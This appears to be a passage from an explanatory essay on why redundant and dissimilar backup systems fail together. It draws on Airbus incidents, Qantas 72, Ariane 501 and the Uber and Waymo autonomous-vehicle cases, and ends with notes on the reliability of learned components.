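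The elevators locked in neutral as the student pulled back to take off. The aircraft rose a little, sank, struck the runway with its engines and then climbed to 1,590 feet. The pilots regained control with the trim wheel and engine thrust, but they did not start using the wheel until 36 seconds after the warning. Both engines lost power on the approach, and the aircraft landed 150 metres short of the runway. Two of the seven people on board had minor injuries, and the aircraft was a write-off.

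Dissimilarity gave some protection here, because the thick oil never disabled the SECs. But the two SECs were identical and received the same input, so having two gave no protection against the design error they shared.

The bureau considers the SECs' behaviour a design weakness. Airbus's safety assessment did not cover this behaviour because it wasn't a failure. Investigators also rechecked the calculated probability of losing both elevators, including the faulty mechanism and the pilot's hand on the trim wheel, and it still met the target. An aircraft can therefore meet its probability target and still lose its elevators to a design error that the calculation leaves out. The trim wheel, which saved the flight, is part of the back-up for which Airbus receives no certification credit.

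### Taipei: three shutdowns in a row

A similar timing problem affected China Airlines flight 202, an A330 that landed at Taipei's Songshan Airport on 14 June 2020 with 87 people on board. All three of its primary computers shut down almost simultaneously at touchdown.

Taiwan's investigators found that the computers switched at touchdown to the steering rules they use on the ground, while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals, according to findings reproduced by ASN, an aviation safety database. The command and monitoring units in the first computer were unusually far out of sync, so their rudder commands differed by more than permitted and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third. Their units were also out of sync, and both computers shut down too.

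The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, all of which help it stop. According to *Serious incident to the Airbus A330 registered B-18302 operated by China Airlines*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, the crew applied full braking and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Nobody was hurt.

The A330's secondary computers can steer the aircraft without the primary ones, but they didn't take over any of these three functions. A dissimilar backup protects only the functions it duplicates, which is easy to overlook in a safety case that credits "the secondary computers" in general.

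In this case, a monitoring check designed to catch wrong commands caused the trouble by raising a false alarm in three computers, one after another. All three were responding to the same landing and the same pedal inputs, which made three false alarms in a row far more likely than if the alarms had been independent.

In the post *A real-world Byzantine failure*, Daniels (2021) identified the incident as an example of the Byzantine Generals problem, in which parts of a system receive different versions of the same information and can't agree on what to do. Daniels added that Boeing designed the 777's flight controls to avoid such failures. In the paper *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, Daniels (2022) argued that a solution the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1982 would have prevented the incident. In methods of this kind, the parts exchange the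 information they received and agree on one version before acting.

Exchanging inputs between channels would be a good remedy for this failure, but it makes the channels less separate. If they settle on a wrong value, they will all use it. Designers have to decide for each signal which risk is worse.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025) describes a triple shutdown at touchdown with the same root cause. It came more than five years after the landing at Taipei and gave operators of the A330-941, a newer version of the aircraft, 12 months to install corrected software.

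### Qantas 72: two good readings out of three

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft had three units that measured airspeed, angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) and other flight data. One began sending brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, found that many of the spikes occurred because the unit had labelled one measurement as another, so an altitude could arrive as an angle of attack.

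The primary computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings but normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the other readings, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as valid and push the nose down to prevent a nonexistent stall.

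Three sensors therefore provided enough information to reject the false value, but the computers' shared algorithm failed to use it. Taking the middle of the three readings would have excluded any single spike, although this method would fail if two units failed together. Different programs would not have helped if they followed the same algorithm. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it.

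Airbus's engineers reviewed, simulated and tested the system in the early 1990s without finding the flaw, and the maker of the data units hadn't foreseen this kind of spike either. Only three episodes are known in the units' 128 million hours of operation.

The false command lasted less than two seconds, and the ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely. It classed the event as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The event was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB considered within the acceptable range for hazardous failures. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, below the $10^{-7}$ limit, but with only one event the 95% upper bound is about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The flight record is therefore not quite long enough to confirm that the design met its target for hazardous failures, let alone a target for catastrophic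 ones.

### The A320 fix of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The A320 lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigators' records. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* adds that the descent probably happened while control was switching between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs).

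JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Airbus (2025) then announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 aircraft might be affected.

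In late November, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected version of the ELAC before each aircraft's next flight, but allowed short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need the change.

Radiation strikes computers more or less at random, so a particle that corrupts one ELAC is unlikely to corrupt the second copy at the same moment. But every ELAC of that version had the same vulnerability, so the number of opportunities for a dangerous error grew with the size of the fleet.

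The A320 has dissimilar secondary computers, but it still had to be modified to keep flying. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, explains that in the worst case an elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. A backup can take over from a computer that stops, but it can't undo the damage a violent movement has done to the tail. To prevent that damage, the monitoring unit has to block the faulty command in time.

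It isn't clear why the aircraft's checks let the nose drop for several seconds. The July directive still lists the ELAC only as a possible contributing factor. If control was switching between the two ELACs, investigators will also have to determine whether the switch ended the dive or helped cause it.

### Ariane 501: an identical backup

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two guidance units with the same hardware and software, one active and one on standby. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that both units had tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one shut down a fraction of a second later.

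The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. The calculation that failed wasn't needed after lift-off. The board also criticised a tendency to design mainly against random hardware failures, which makes it seem sensible to shut down a unit and switch to its copy.

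A dissimilar backup might have saved the first Ariane 5, but a second team working from Ariane 4's flight data could also have chosen a 16-bit integer. The backup would have needed different assumptions about the flight, or at least a safer response to a value that didn't fit in 16 bits.

### Cars that detected the hazard

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar detected her soon after the radar did.

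The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. When it finally detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a one-second delay that Uber had added to limit false alarms prevented emergency braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone.

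The different sensors had therefore worked as designed, but the software that used all their data made the combination ineffective. A second complete perception channel, as in Mobileye's design, might have helped if it had tracked Herzberg consistently. It would not have removed the one-second delay, because that came later, in software that both channels would have shared.

The car also had a dissimilar second channel, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. That is decent evidence for a separate braking system, though it comes from Volvo's simulations of its own product.

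More recent recalls also point to the software that processes the sensors' output. Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, yet in May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 of them because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A thin chain may be hard for all three sensors to detect, or the software may have detected it and misjudged it. Waymo's remedy was new software, which is consistent with either explanation. In December 2025, it issued another software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Any of these sensors can easily detect a bus, so the problem was more likely in how the cars decided to respond, which a fourth type of sensor would not fix.

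### The successes that nobody counts

These cases are good evidence of where common causes enter, but not of how often dissimilar channels fail together, because investigators mostly examine flights and drives that went wrong. If a dissimilar backup worked 99 times in 100 and investigators examined only the failure, the public record would contain one failure and no successes.

Tallinn is an exception. The secondary computers (SECs) took over successfully four times before failing on the fifth attempt, and the four successes are publicly known only because of that failure. Four successes in five attempts is still a poor estimate of the SECs' reliability, because every attempt involved the same aircraft, the same thick oil and the same manoeuvre.

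Airlines and manufacturers could produce a much better estimate from the faults and changes of control that flight computers already record. A manufacturer could count how often a primary computer stopped performing a function and how often the dissimilar one then performed it correctly. The count would still miss cases in which both channels calculated the same wrong answer and no computer recorded a fault.

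None of the aircraft in these cases relied on a learned component for flight control, so their records give no failure rate for one. The car cases do involve learned perception, but they cover one test vehicle and fleets whose software changes often. The errors in those cases were also far more frequent than would be acceptable in aviation.

Learned components also differ from conventional software in how they can be corrected after an accident. Investigators could trace the Qantas dive to a 1.2-second rule, Airbus could replace the rule, and the ATSB could then assure passengers that the same type of accident would not happen again. Retraining a neural network after it misses a pedestrian gives no such assurance. A manufacturer with two learned channels would also have to check whether retraining one had made it more likely to fail at the same time as the other.
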